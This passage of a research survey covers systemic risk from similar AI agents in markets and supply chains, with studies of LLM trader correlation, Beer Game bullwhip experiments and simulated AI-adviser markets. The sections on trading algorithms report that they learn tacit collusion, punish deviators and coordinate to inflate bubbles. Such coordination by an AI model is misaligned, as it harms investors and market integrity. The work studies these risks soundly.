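The non-corrective part of a single model's trades had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over any number of such models could not reduce the variance below 0.010. Dividing 0.010 by 0.021 gives a correlation of 0.48, so a thousand such agents would count as about 2.1 independent agents.

These figures come from only seven models, and each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. Several of the models were small and cheap, and the most capable was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so expecting stronger models to be even more alike is an extrapolation. Averaging five answers also removes some of the randomness of a single answer, so two agents that each decide once would be less alike than the averages suggest. However, two agents running the same model may be more alike than two running different ones.

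Ross and colleagues suggest that capable models may agree because their training data overlap or because they are trained towards the answers that people prefer, but they leave the question open. Another possibility is that weak models answer more erratically, which limits how much their answers can correlate. In that case, greater capability could raise the correlation and still lower the risk. If the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while the variance of each agent's trades halves from 0.030 to 0.015, the effective number of agents in a large population falls from 3.3 to 2, but the variance floor also falls, from 0.0090 to 0.0075. An assessor therefore needs to know both the correlation and the size of the trades.

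### When every agent reads the same false commentary

Ross and colleagues then put LLM traders into a simulated market with one asset for 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and dropped to 90 in round 66. All the LLM agents in a run used the same model and saw a noisy estimate of the true value. Noise traders, who buy and sell at random, made up the rest of the market.

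The price followed the true value more closely as LLM agents replaced noise traders. With LLM agents alone, the average error was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it traded most heavily on any gap it saw between price and value. Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general tests but traded the most cautiously. The agents' similarity didn't harm average pricing here because their shared estimate was roughly right.

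In another experiment, every agent read the same eight comments in each round. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, the agents still priced the asset better than noise traders. When all eight comments claimed that the displayed estimate was 25–30% too high, the pricing error grew with the LLM agents' share of the market. With only LLM agents trading, the error was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders.

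Suppose the true value has just risen to 120 and the price is still 100. An agent that takes 25% off the estimate aims for 90, so it sells when it should buy. Under the neutral commentary, all of the orders moved the price towards the true value, but under the false commentary only 42% of Sonnet's, 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's did.

The false comments also instructed agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment tests both how readily the models follow bad advice and how alike they are. The noise traders had an unfair advantage because they read nothing and so could not be misled by the comments. Ross and colleagues used three models, with five runs per condition in the first market experiment and three in the second, and did not test how the results change with the number of agents. The market had no lenders to force sales, so the selling multiplier could not enlarge the error.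 Real traders with their own sources and enough cash might have bought from the misled agents.

### Same model, same data, same risk rule or same holdings

Agents can act alike for several reasons, and each calls for a different check.

| What the agents share | How it makes them act together | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | They give similar answers to the same question | Change the model but keep the data and portfolios |
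| Data | One false report misleads them all | Give the agents separate sources |
| Risk rule | A rise in volatility cuts all their limits at once | Replay a volatile week and count the agents that must sell |
| Holdings | One fund's sales cause losses at the others | Compare portfolios asset by asset |

Ross and colleagues split the variance of non-corrective trading in a similar way, into a part shared by agents with the same model, a part shared by everyone in the market, and a part specific to each agent. Suppose these parts make up 20%, 30% and 50% of the variance. If a thousand agents all run one model, the correlation between any two of them is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and together they count as about two independent agents. If every agent runs a different model, the correlation falls to 0.3, and they count as about 3.3. Even that gain assumes that different models have nothing in common, which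 the experiment on capable models contradicts.

In the simulated market, the largest shared influence on the agents was their starting portfolio. They all began with the same cash and stock, so they reached their limits at about the same time.

Nagaraj and Lee, whose model of agents that copy one another came up earlier, also consider agents built on the same general-purpose model, known as a foundation model. In their theory, adding more of these agents cannot bring the average loss in the worst cases below a certain level. They conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model before trouble starts. The example above suggests that this would help only partly if the agents still shared data, rules and holdings.

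Public data do not yet show that AI has made real funds more alike. *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compared US investment advisers that disclose AI use with those that do not. The returns of the disclosing advisers' funds did not clearly move together more, and in one version of the analysis they moved together less. These funds' sales in periods of stress overlapped slightly more, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference.

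The two AI classifiers that sorted advisers by their disclosures agreed only weakly. An adviser that discloses that it uses AI may use it for something other than trading, and the filings do not show which advisers use the same model. Meng and Chen say a direct test would require supervisors to record when each firm started using a model, where the model came from, which decisions it affects and when people overrule it.

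### August 2007

Funds can be dangerously alike without knowing it, as many quantitative funds found in August 2007. These funds used statistical models to buy shares rated as cheap and sell short (borrow and sell) an equal value of shares rated as expensive, so a rise or fall in the whole market should have had little effect on them.

On Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August, the market moved relatively little, but these funds lost heavily. They lost more on Thursday, then recovered much of their losses on Friday as prices reversed. Press reports put month-to-date losses at 5% to 30% for some of the industry's most consistently profitable funds.

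*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) suggests that at least one large fund or bank trading desk had to close a similar portfolio quickly, perhaps because of margin calls on unrelated credit investments. That would have meant selling shares that the other funds owned and buying back shares that they had sold short. Suppose a fund has £25 million of capital, owns £100 million of shares and has sold short another £100 million. If the shares it owns fall by 2% and the others rise by 2%, it loses £4 million, or 16% of its capital, even though the market as a whole has not moved. If it then cuts its positions to reduce risk, it pushes prices further in the same directions.

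Each fund's portfolio typically held several hundred positions and looked well diversified, but the fund could not see how many others held the same positions. Khandani and Lo list this lack of awareness among the likely causes, along with rising leverage. Competition had reduced the profit on each trade, so funds needed to borrow more to earn the returns their investors expected.

Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy that buys the previous day's worst-performing shares and sells the best-performing ones. It lost heavily in the same week. It had shown no sign of stress in the crisis of August 1998, which suggests that the funds had become more exposed to one another since then. Khandani and Lo call their explanation tentative.

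In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual trades. Their simulations suggest a 45-minute burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one from the morning of Monday, 6 August, until 1 p.m. The worst losses came later. From 8 August, market makers also temporarily withdrew capital, so the other funds were trying to cut their positions just as the market's slack disappeared.

Similar methods had led these funds to similar holdings, and similar loss limits then made them sell. This could happen without a shared model or supplier. An assessor who asked each fund about its model might have heard many different answers and missed the overlap, which a regulator with all the portfolios could have added up.

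### How a more accurate shared algorithm can make results worse

The usual danger of monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model, data or rule, is a shock that hits them all. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can also do harm without such a shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in random order and taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own reviewers, whose ranking is independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

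For example, suppose only one applicant is any good. Each firm's reviewers rank that person first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. A wrong ranking puts the good applicant last. If both firms use their own reviewers, the firm that chooses first finds the good applicant 60% of the time, and when it fails, the other still has a 60% chance, so together they succeed 84% of the time. If both use the algorithm, they succeed only 80% of the time, because when it fails for one firm, it fails for the other.

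Each firm still prefers the algorithm. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm has a 40% chance of hiring the good applicant if it also uses the algorithm and a 36% chance if it uses its own reviewers. If its rival uses reviewers, the chances are 56% with the algorithm and 42% with reviewers. Both firms therefore switch, and each ends up with a 40% chance instead of the 42% it had before the algorithm existed.

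Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the general result under two conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however good the reviewers are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose even though it would leave both worse off. The same could happen to two purchasing agents that use the same service to rank suppliers, if each supplier can take only one of them.

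Critics reply that the loss is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the welfare loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the harm is at most modest when firms can choose whether to adopt the shared algorithm. It also points out that a shared algorithm could combine all the information separate algorithms would have used. In its simulations, such a combined algorithm did best, separate algorithms came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm came last.

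These replies are persuasive about average results but less reassuring about systemic risk, because a combined algorithm that makes fewer mistakes still makes each one everywhere at once. Whether fewer but simultaneous mistakes are better depends on how much slack is left to absorb them.

### Trading algorithms that learn to coordinate

Similar agents would make similar decisions even if they never interacted. Coordination is different because each agent's behaviour depends on how the others respond. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simple trading algorithms can learn to coordinate without communicating.

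In the main simulations, two speculators know the exact value of an asset before they trade. They trade with noise traders, with investors who ignore new information, and with a market maker who sets the price. Heavy trading by the speculators moves the price towards the true value and so reduces their profit. Both would earn more if both traded less, but each has an incentive to trade more while the other holds back.

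Each speculator uses Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the profit to expect from every possible order in every situation. After each trade, it updates one entry:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit just made + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation).

Each speculator usually places the order with the highest estimate, but early in training it often tries others at random. Both speculators use the same algorithm with the same settings, and retain only the previous period's price and asset value.

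When there is little noise and many investors ignore new information, the speculators learn to trade less aggressively and to punish departures from that restraint. The team tested this by adding an unexpected order to the market after training. When the order was only 0.25% of a speculator's usual order, neither speculator reacted. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both traded much more aggressively for about two periods and then returned to normal. The reaction was similar for all three sizes, as one would expect if the punishment starts once the price moves past a threshold. On a scale where 0 is full competition and 1 is a perfect cartel, the speculators averaged about 0.75, and their profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

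When there is a lot of noise, the speculators hold back because of a flaw in how they learn. A large order sometimes loses a lot of money because noise traders happen to push the price the wrong way. The algorithm then estimates that orders of that size earn little and stops placing them, so it never learns that the loss was bad luck. It does correct estimates that are too high, because it keeps placing those orders. Large orders have the most variable results, so both speculators gradually abandon them. Dou and colleagues call this collusion too, but the speculators behave alike because they share the same flaw, not because they respond to each other.

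The same flaw could cause a run on an investment fund. A European Central Bank research bulletin from May 2026 describes Q-learning investors who could withdraw their money for a small, certain return or stay and risk losing everything. Each default they experienced in training lowered their estimate of what staying was worth, and they withdrew too often.

Dou and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept. Training took between 20 million and 50 billion trading periods. At one period a second during normal trading hours, that would take from three years to more than 8,000, although a firm could train its agents in a simulator. Real speculators are rarely certain of an asset's value. LLM agents also learn differently, so these results do not show how they would behave.

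*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a later paper from the same group, models trading algorithms that can plan. Its market has a few informed speculators, trend followers who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs who trade against wrong prices but have limited money. Suppose the speculators buy together and push the price of an asset worth £100 to £104. Trend followers then buy and push it to £110, and the speculators sell to them before the price falls back. The speculators can also do the reverse and profit from an artificial slump.

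Coordinating to inflate a bubble should be hard to sustain. Once the price is far too high, each speculator wants to sell before the others, and if no bubble forms, the others can do little to punish whoever didn't join in. In simulations, speculators with a planning module still learned to coordinate without communicating when trend-following was strong. Goldstein (2026), in slides for an ECB forum, reports that this made prices more volatile, and notes that data on real AI traders are too limited to readily test this outside simulations.

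Trend followers sell into a falling market, as the portfolio insurers did in 1987, and arbitrageurs' spare capital is the slack that normally limits the damage. Speculators that plan ahead could therefore profit from finding where that slack is thin. Replaying recorded prices to one agent at a time would reveal agents that trade alike, but it would miss this search for thin slack, because recorded prices do not respond to the agent's trades.

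## Test supply-chain agents together, over repeated runs

Recorded orders, like recorded prices, do not change in response to the agent being tested. In a working supply chain, a purchasing agent's orders change how much stock its suppliers have left and what they order in turn, so an agent that does well against last year's data may still cause trouble. A tester therefore has to run several firms' agents together. Most researchers do this with the Beer Game, a classroom exercise that grew out of Jay Forrester's work on swings in factory production.

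The game's four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player receives a delivery, ships what its customer ordered and decides how much to order from the next player up the chain. The factory decides how much to brew. Orders take a week or two to reach the supplier, and goods take about two weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs 0.5 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs 1. The players try to keep the whole chain's cost down, but they cannot talk to one another, and only the retailer knows what people are buying. In the standard version, customers buy four cases a week for four weeks and eight a week after that. That one increase usually makes the factory's orders shoot up and then collapse. Economists use the term "bullwhip effect" for the way swings grow from the customer up to the factory.

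### Why orders swing more at the factory than in the shop

Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang identified four causes in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997). A firm that forecasts from its customers' orders mistakes part of a chance rise for a lasting one and orders extra stock to match. Firms that save up their orders, perhaps to fill a lorry, turn steady sales into occasional large orders. Temporary discounts lead customers to buy several weeks' supply at once and then nothing. When a supplier rations scarce goods, customers order more than they need.

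Suppose a supplier has 100 controllers and two manufacturers need 100 each. If both order 100, the supplier fills half of each order and each manufacturer gets 50. If one orders 300 instead, the supplier can fill only a quarter of each order, which gives that manufacturer 75 and its rival 25. Once both order 300, each is back to 50, but the supplier sees orders for 600 controllers when the manufacturers need only 200. It may build capacity for orders that disappear as soon as deliveries return to normal.

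Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue removed all four causes in a 2006 experiment, and human players still produced a bullwhip. One reason is that people neglect the supply line, the goods they have ordered but not yet received. A player who is ten cases short orders ten more, is still short the next week because nothing has arrived, and orders another ten. John Sterman's estimates from an earlier experiment imply that players counted only about a third of their supply line.

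Forecasting alone can produce large swings. Frank Chen, Zvi Drezner, Jennifer Ryan and David Simchi-Levi worked out how large in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000). Suppose a firm waits *L* periods for a delivery and wants enough stock, including goods on order, to cover *L* periods of average demand. It takes the average over the last *p* periods. Each period, the newest figure enters the average and the oldest drops out, so the firm replaces what it has just sold and adds the change in its target:

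order = newest demand + (*L*/*p*) × (newest demand − oldest demand).

The newest demand therefore counts 1 + *L*/*p* times and the oldest counts −*L*/*p* times. If demand is independent from one period to the next, the variance of the orders is the variance of demand multiplied by

(1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*².

This is a lower bound, because a firm that also keeps recalculating its safety stock adds further swings.

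With a lead time of two periods and a four-period average, each stage multiplies the variance of orders by at least 2.5. Over four stages the multiplier is 2.5⁴, or about 39, so the factory's orders typically swing six times as far as customer demand. If every stage forecasts from shared data on customer demand, the delays add up but the multipliers no longer compound. Putting the total delay of eight periods into the formula gives 13. Sharing the data removes two thirds of the variance, but each stage still has to adjust its stock whenever the forecast changes. An eight-period average lowers the 39 to about 7 and the 13 to about 5, but it also slows the response to real changes in demand.

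### Identical games with different results

LLM agents add another source of swings, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to LLM agents and compared them with teams drawn from more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. The student teams' average cost over 20 weeks was 3,207. Older models did much worse, with GPT-4o mini at 7,093 and Llama 3.3 70B at 11,743. GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick cost about 2,100, and the small model Qwen-3 4B cost 728. With a spending limit and shared data on customer demand, the Qwen agents' cost fell to 652, 80% below the student average. (The detailed results list these runs under a different model, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct.)

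A few disastrous student games account for much of the 80% figure. The 11 student results range from 696 to 8,785, even after Long and colleagues excluded a team with a cost of 208,920. The median student result was 1,735, so the best agents' costs were 62% lower than the median team's and 6% lower than the best team's.

Two models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke the ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, describes these failures as answers in the wrong format. The consequences depend on what the ordering software does with an answer it cannot read. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) found that test software had treated failed calls to a model as orders for zero units. This affected 22 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 288 decisions, making its orders look more erratic and adding rule violations the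 model had not made. A company's purchasing system could treat failed calls the same way, and then no goods would arrive.

Averages also hide how much the results vary. Long and colleagues ran a 25-week version of the game 30 times for each set-up, with the same customer demand and instructions every time.

| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
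|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after joint training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

To describe this instability, Long and colleagues compare the orders that the same stage places in the same week of different games. Agent bullwhip occurs when the variance of those orders grows from one stage to the next, or from one week to the next. The untrained Qwen retailer ordered nearly the same amounts in every game. The wholesaler's orders differed more between games, the distributor's and factory's differed most, and the differences widened over the weeks. If a factory's orders rose and fell the same way in every game, it could have a severe ordinary bullwhip but no agent bullwhip.

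A simplified model shows how small inconsistencies grow. Each agent updates its forecast by giving a weight *λ* to the latest order and 1 − *λ* to its previous forecast. It aims to hold *θ* periods of forecast demand, but misses that target by a random amount with variance *σ*². In the lower bound that Long and colleagues prove, each stage multiplies the variance coming from the stage below by

*Γ* = 1 + 2*θλ* + 2*θ*²*λ*²/(2 − *λ*)

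and adds 2*σ*² of its own. The 2 is there because an agent that orders one case too many this week orders one too few next week to correct it.

Suppose *θ* is 3 and *λ* is 0.2, which makes *Γ* 2.6, and each agent typically misses its target by one case. Even if customers buy the same amount every week, the variance of orders is at least 2 at the retailer, 7 at the wholesaler, 21 at the distributor and 56 at the factory. The factory's orders typically vary by about seven and a half cases, although no agent misses its target by more than a case or so. When Long and colleagues held customer demand at four cases a week, the real agents' orders also diverged, most of all upstream.

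A common remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask the model many times and take the most frequent reply. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 replies for every order, and the games varied about as much as before. They attribute this to the model's lack of a sound ordering policy. It overreacts to unfilled orders or forgets the supply line, and more replies repeat the same mistake. This explanation is incomplete, because an agent that made the same mistake every time would produce the same game every time. Some of the votes must have been so close that the most frequent reply changed from one game to the next, and the chain then enlarged the difference.

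Amar shows how easily this can mislead a tester. In that experiment, a fire stopped the last supplier in a four-firm chain for three periods. GPT-6 Luna played the same three demand sequences with the fire in each of two rounds, and no calls failed in those games. In one sequence, the variance of the factory's orders was 7 times that of customer demand in the first round and 113 times in the second. In the second round, the fire seemed to make the factory's swings about six times as large. In the first, it seemed to make hardly any difference, although failed calls had affected that round's games without a fire.

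### Joint training and spending limits

Long and colleagues reduced the instability by training Qwen-3 4B on the game with reinforcement learning. At each training step, the model played a group of games, and the software compared each order with those the same stage had placed in the same week of the other games. Orders followed by lower costs became more likely. Customer demand was random in training, unlike the one-step pattern in the test. After training, the average cost fell by 40%, the highest cost fell by 52%, and no order in any game reached 100 cases.

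Training four separate models, each on its own stage's costs, did not work. Orders remained erratic, and the chain cost more than with the untrained model. Long and colleagues conclude that agents need feedback from the whole chain, but their results suggest that the improvement from joint training may have come from sharing a model. They also tried scoring orders by the whole chain's cost, but the best version of joint training, the one in the table, scored each order by the later costs of the stage that placed it. It differed from the failed version because all four stages trained and used a single model, which therefore learned from every position in the chain. Separate companies could copy this only by pooling their training data and running the same model, so they would get steadier orders by creating a monoculture.

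The spending limit is far easier to adopt. Each agent could spend no more than twice the total customer demand, which stopped it from placing huge orders when it ran short. Without any training, the limit cut the average cost by 22% and the highest cost by 45%. It added little after joint training. Setting the limit requires a rough idea of what total demand will be. After a long outage, a firm may need to order far more than usual to refill its shelves, and a limit set for normal weeks could prevent that. The factory in this game never fails, so the experiment cannot show how much a delay in restocking would cost.

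### Do better agents and more information help?

Upgrading one firm's agent can raise costs for the others. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, built supply chains from weaker models (DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4.1) and stronger ones (DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5), and ran each arrangement 32 times. The chain's total cost was 751 with four DeepSeek-V3 agents and 487 with four DeepSeek-R1 agents. But when a stronger model replaced a weaker one at only the wholesaler, distributor or factory stage, that stage's cost fell and the chain's total cost rose. The stronger agent was better at limiting its own costs, but it still worked from orders that the weaker agents had distorted.

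Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*. When they replaced two agents in a chain of small Llama models with stronger ones, the chain's orders became about as steady as those of a chain made up entirely of a much more capable Qwen model. The two results are compatible, because the two stronger agents here were neighbours who could see each other's information, whereas the lone stronger agent had no such information. This experiment also measured swings in orders and did not report costs. In the same study, sharing information between two neighbours helped nearly as much as sharing it along the whole chain. This is useful because a firm may be willing to share its stock figures with one supplier but not with four.

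The evidence on which data agents should share is less clear. Jiang and colleagues gave every agent the stock and unfilled orders of all four stages, which lowered the cost of the DeepSeek-V3 chain from 751 to 585. Long and colleagues found that sharing the current week's customer demand helped every model they tested, while sharing figures on stock and goods in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. The two studies used different models and demand patterns, which may be enough to explain the different results. Jiang and colleagues' comparison is also flawed because only the agents given shared data were told to make "globally optimal decisions". Some of the improvement may have come from that instruction.

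Agents can also exchange information by messaging each other. In *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain*, Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues (2024) designed ways for neighbouring agents to negotiate until they agreed on stock decisions. Negotiation worked best in some situations, and giving agents calculation tools in others. Joo and colleagues cite this work as evidence that negotiation can reduce the bullwhip. But in Amar's experiment, agents' orders swung more than customer demand at every stage, even though the agents had a public message board and most of their messages shared orders, stock levels or forecasts.

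Researchers disagree on whether LLM agents produce a bullwhip in normal conditions. Jiang and colleagues found one with every model they tested. Joo and colleagues used almost the same delays, costs and demand, but found that orders varied less than customer demand at every stage. They used newer models (two from the Claude 5.5 generation, plus GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol) and instructed their agents to minimise the whole chain's cost. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so the reason for the improvement is unknown.

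The ratios in Amar's results are very high partly because demand was steady. Customers bought 12 units a period, give or take 3. If every number from 9 to 15 is equally likely, demand has a variance of 4, while orders that alternate between 0 and 24 have a variance of 144, or 36 times as much. Two of the three models ordered this way, placing no order in 39% to 60% of their decisions. Because the bullwhip ratio depends on how steady demand is, a tester should also report costs and shortages.

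### Over-ordering before and during a shortage

The standard Beer Game cannot show how agents behave when supply runs short, because its factory can always brew more. The typhoon experiment by Joo and colleagues, in which agents overreacted to a warning that a port might close, comes closer. Only the importer received goods through the port, so only it could usefully stock up. With three of the four models, the wholesaler and retailer stocked up as well. In the Claude Sonnet 5.5 chain, the wholesaler's extra orders drained the importer's stock just as its deliveries stopped, and the importer's backlog tripled. This looks like the over-ordering that rationing causes, but here a forecast alone triggered it.

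The Sonnet agents also neglected the supply line most, counting at most 27% of it, compared with 47% to 90% for the other three models. Their importer kept ordering more while the port was shut. The warning cost their chain about six times the typhoon's expected cost to a chain run by a simple ordering rule. False alarms, in which the port stayed open, caused 44% to 90% of the losses from the warning, depending on the model.

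This experiment also provides some evidence that agents don't always remove slack. Without a warning, the port closure added 55 to the cost of the chain with the simple rule, but only about 15 to the Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 chains, because those agents had been holding more stock. In normal conditions, that extra stock helped make the two chains 44% and 77% more expensive to run. LLM agents that order by judgement may hold too much stock, and an owner who notices the expense is likely to give them an optimiser or tell them to hold less.

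*ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a more realistic setting, drug shortages. It cites a 2009 case in which two large makers of the anaesthetic propofol stopped production and the one remaining supplier could not make up the difference. LLM agents play the manufacturers, a group of hospitals and the US drug regulator. Manufacturers can pay for extra capacity, which becomes available one period later, but each risks a loss if its competitors expand too. The regulator has to use its announcements to encourage that investment without causing the hospitals to hoard. According to the summary by Joo and colleagues, issuing alerts before a shortage was confirmed more than doubled stockpiling and left total supply largely unchanged.

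None of these experiments reproduces the race for scarce controllers. Each supplier in the Beer Game and its variants has one customer, and *ShortageSim* treats all hospitals as a single buyer. An agent in these tests can order too much, but it cannot gain by taking goods from a rival, so the tests leave out the incentive that makes rationing so damaging.

### A test for a real supply network

An assessor can combine the useful parts of these experiments into one test. For the ten pump manufacturers, it would go as follows:

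1. Build a simulated network with all ten manufacturers, the four controller plants and each plant's real capacity. Give each manufacturer the model, instructions and data that its real agent uses, so that the mix of models is realistic.
2. Generate 20 sequences of customer demand and run each one 20 times. Differences between runs of the same sequence come from the agents.
3. Start with a long quiet period in which the agents set their own stock targets and may drop or add suppliers. Plants that lose all their customers close.
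4. Stop plant A for four months in one version, issue a false warning in another, and leave everything running in a third. Use the same demand sequences in all three.
5. Repeat the test with a simple ordering rule in place of the agents, to show how much of the damage comes from the network itself.
6. Report the average cost, the average of the worst 5% of runs and the largest number of manufacturers idle at once. Count customers' losses as well as the manufacturers' own, and list failed calls separately.

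Running 20 sequences 20 times each gives 400 games per version. The worst 5% is then 20 games, enough for a rough average, while the worst 5% of 30 games is only one or two. A disaster that occurs in 1% of games has a 74% chance of not appearing in 30 games, but only a 2% chance of not appearing in 400. Repeated runs need not be expensive, at least with small models. Amar's entire pilot cost less than a dollar.

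Published tests cover several of these steps, but none covers them all. Long and colleagues repeated identical games and reported the highest cost, but did not include an outage or mix their models. Both studies by Jiang and colleagues mixed models but left out disruptions. Amar included a disruption, as did Joo and colleagues, but every chain used a single model, and neither study reported the average of the worst cases. *SCSimulator* (2026), a visual tool built on simulations with LLM agents, covers the choice of partners, but agents in the Beer Game experiments cannot change suppliers.

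The disruption tests with ordering chains lack a long quiet period, which matters most for judging slack. The fire in Amar's game starts in period 5 and the typhoon closes the port on day 17, so the agents have little calm time in which to learn that a buffer looks unnecessary. For the pump manufacturers, a test that began with the fire would measure how well agents handle a shortage but miss the decisions that left plant D as the only alternative. Lengthening the quiet period with each run would also show whether the agents' stock settles or keeps falling towards the critical buffer level.

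## Simulate a market full of trading agents

An agent's order in a market changes the price, rather than the other agents' stock as in the Beer Game, and other agents may respond by trading. A market simulation therefore needs a rule for how orders move prices, as well as agents, information for them to see, and a way for liquidity to dry up. It also has to record how large the rare price falls are, because they can get much worse while prices look normal on most days.

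*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market of AI agents that manage ordinary investors' savings. It is a useful example because it tests safeguards as well as risks.

### How the simulated market works

Thousands of agents, each with one client, trade 20 shares for several years. In the main case, the agents together hold 5% of the market. Each simulated day has five steps:

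1. Every share receives a return from real history. The simulation draws blocks of about 20 consecutive days from the records of 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022, so turbulent days stay together.
2. Each agent forms an opinion about which shares will do well. Part of the opinion is common to all AI models, part is specific to the agent's own model, and part is specific to the client. Agents also expect recent price trends to continue.
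3. An agent acts on a new opinion only if its client talks to it that day. The chance is at least 10%, and rises to 40% after a market move of twice the usual size.
4. Every agent checks its client's risk. Half of the agents have a volatility target, and sell half of the client's shares if measured volatility rises to twice the target. Three in ten have a drawdown rule, which halves the client's holdings once the portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak.
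5. The agents place their orders immediately, and the orders move prices.

Other investors appear only through the rule for price impact. Let *F* be the agents' net sales that the market has not yet absorbed, measured in days of normal trading volume, and let *σ* be the current daily volatility. Then

price fall caused by the agents = *σ* × √*F*.

The market absorbs 5% of *F* each day. When daily volatility, *σ*, is 1%, unabsorbed sales equal to 4% of a day's volume lower the price by 0.2%, and sales equal to 16% lower it by 0.4%. Four times as much selling therefore doubles the fall. This square-root rule comes from research by Bouchaud and others on large orders. Liquidity falls because the agents' own sales raise *σ*, and when *σ* doubles, the same sale moves the price twice as far.

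The simulation keeps the agents' effect on prices separate from the historical returns. Kohli's main measure is "synchronized liquidation at risk", or tail selling for short. It is the smallest five-day fall in the market index that the agents alone cause in the worst 1% of cases. If tail selling is 1.4%, the agents push the index down by at least 1.4% in one five-day period out of a hundred. The figure is a threshold, so it does not show how far the agents push the index down in the worst of those periods.

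For comparison, Kohli simulated conventional robo-advisers, programs that manage portfolios by fixed rules. They use the same opinions as the agents but review each client and check risk only once every 21 trading days. Different clients are reviewed on different days.

### Two independent investors

Kohli took the model providers' market shares from worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5%. The correlation between different models, 0.48, comes from Ross and colleagues' experiment on LLM traders. Kohli also assumed that 40% of the variation in opinions is specific to the client. With these settings, the average correlation between two agents' opinions is about 0.49, so any large number of agents is equivalent to about 2.0 independent investors. Spreading the clients evenly over a very large number of providers would raise the equivalent number only to 3.5.

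Kohli gives no source for the 40%, a number that strongly affects the result. If 20% of the variation were specific to the client, the agents would count as 1.5 investors; at 90%, they would count as 12. The figure of 2.0 also describes the agents' opinions, not their trades.

### What makes market-wide selling worse

Tail selling grows roughly with the square root of the agents' share of the market, as one would expect from the impact rule. It is 0.62% when agents hold 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%.

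The agents' speed also matters. They check risk every day and trade at once, while the robo-advisers' reviews spread the same decisions over a month. Tail selling is 1.47 to 1.90 times as large with the agents, depending on adoption. These ratios are uncertain because they come from only three runs at each level of adoption. At a 5% share, the ratio is 1.82 with a margin of error of 0.79, so the true difference could be very small.

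Changing the mix of model providers has almost no effect on tail selling. A market in which every agent uses the same model does no worse than one with many models, even though its agents' opinions are much more alike.

Supervisors would not see the danger in ordinary volatility. In a ten-year simulation, the index had an annual volatility of 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when they held 15% of the market. Kohli therefore built another measure for supervisors to monitor. It multiplies price impact by volatility and by the square root of how much the agents' combined trading varies from day to day, with an adjustment for feedback.

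Kohli tested this index on 240 simulated markets with randomly chosen settings. Its value in the first half of each simulation explained 56% of the variation in tail selling in the second half. The agents' share of the market explained 23%, and the concentration of providers explained none. The test favoured the index, because the index and the simulated markets use the same square-root rule. Even so, the average error was 0.39 percentage points, large compared with the median tail selling of 0.87%.

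### Why shared opinions crowd single stocks and shared rules move the market

Suppose all the agents like share A and dislike share B. They buy £10 million of A and sell £10 million of B. A rises and B falls, but an index of the two hardly moves. Then volatility rises, and the agents' risk rules require them to hold fewer shares. They sell £10 million of each, and the index falls.

Kohli checked this by making the agents act more strongly on their opinions. The largest five-day moves in single shares, relative to the market, grew from 3.3% to 4.5%, while tail selling stayed about the same. Similar opinions can therefore lead many clients to buy or sell the same company's shares without causing a market-wide fall.

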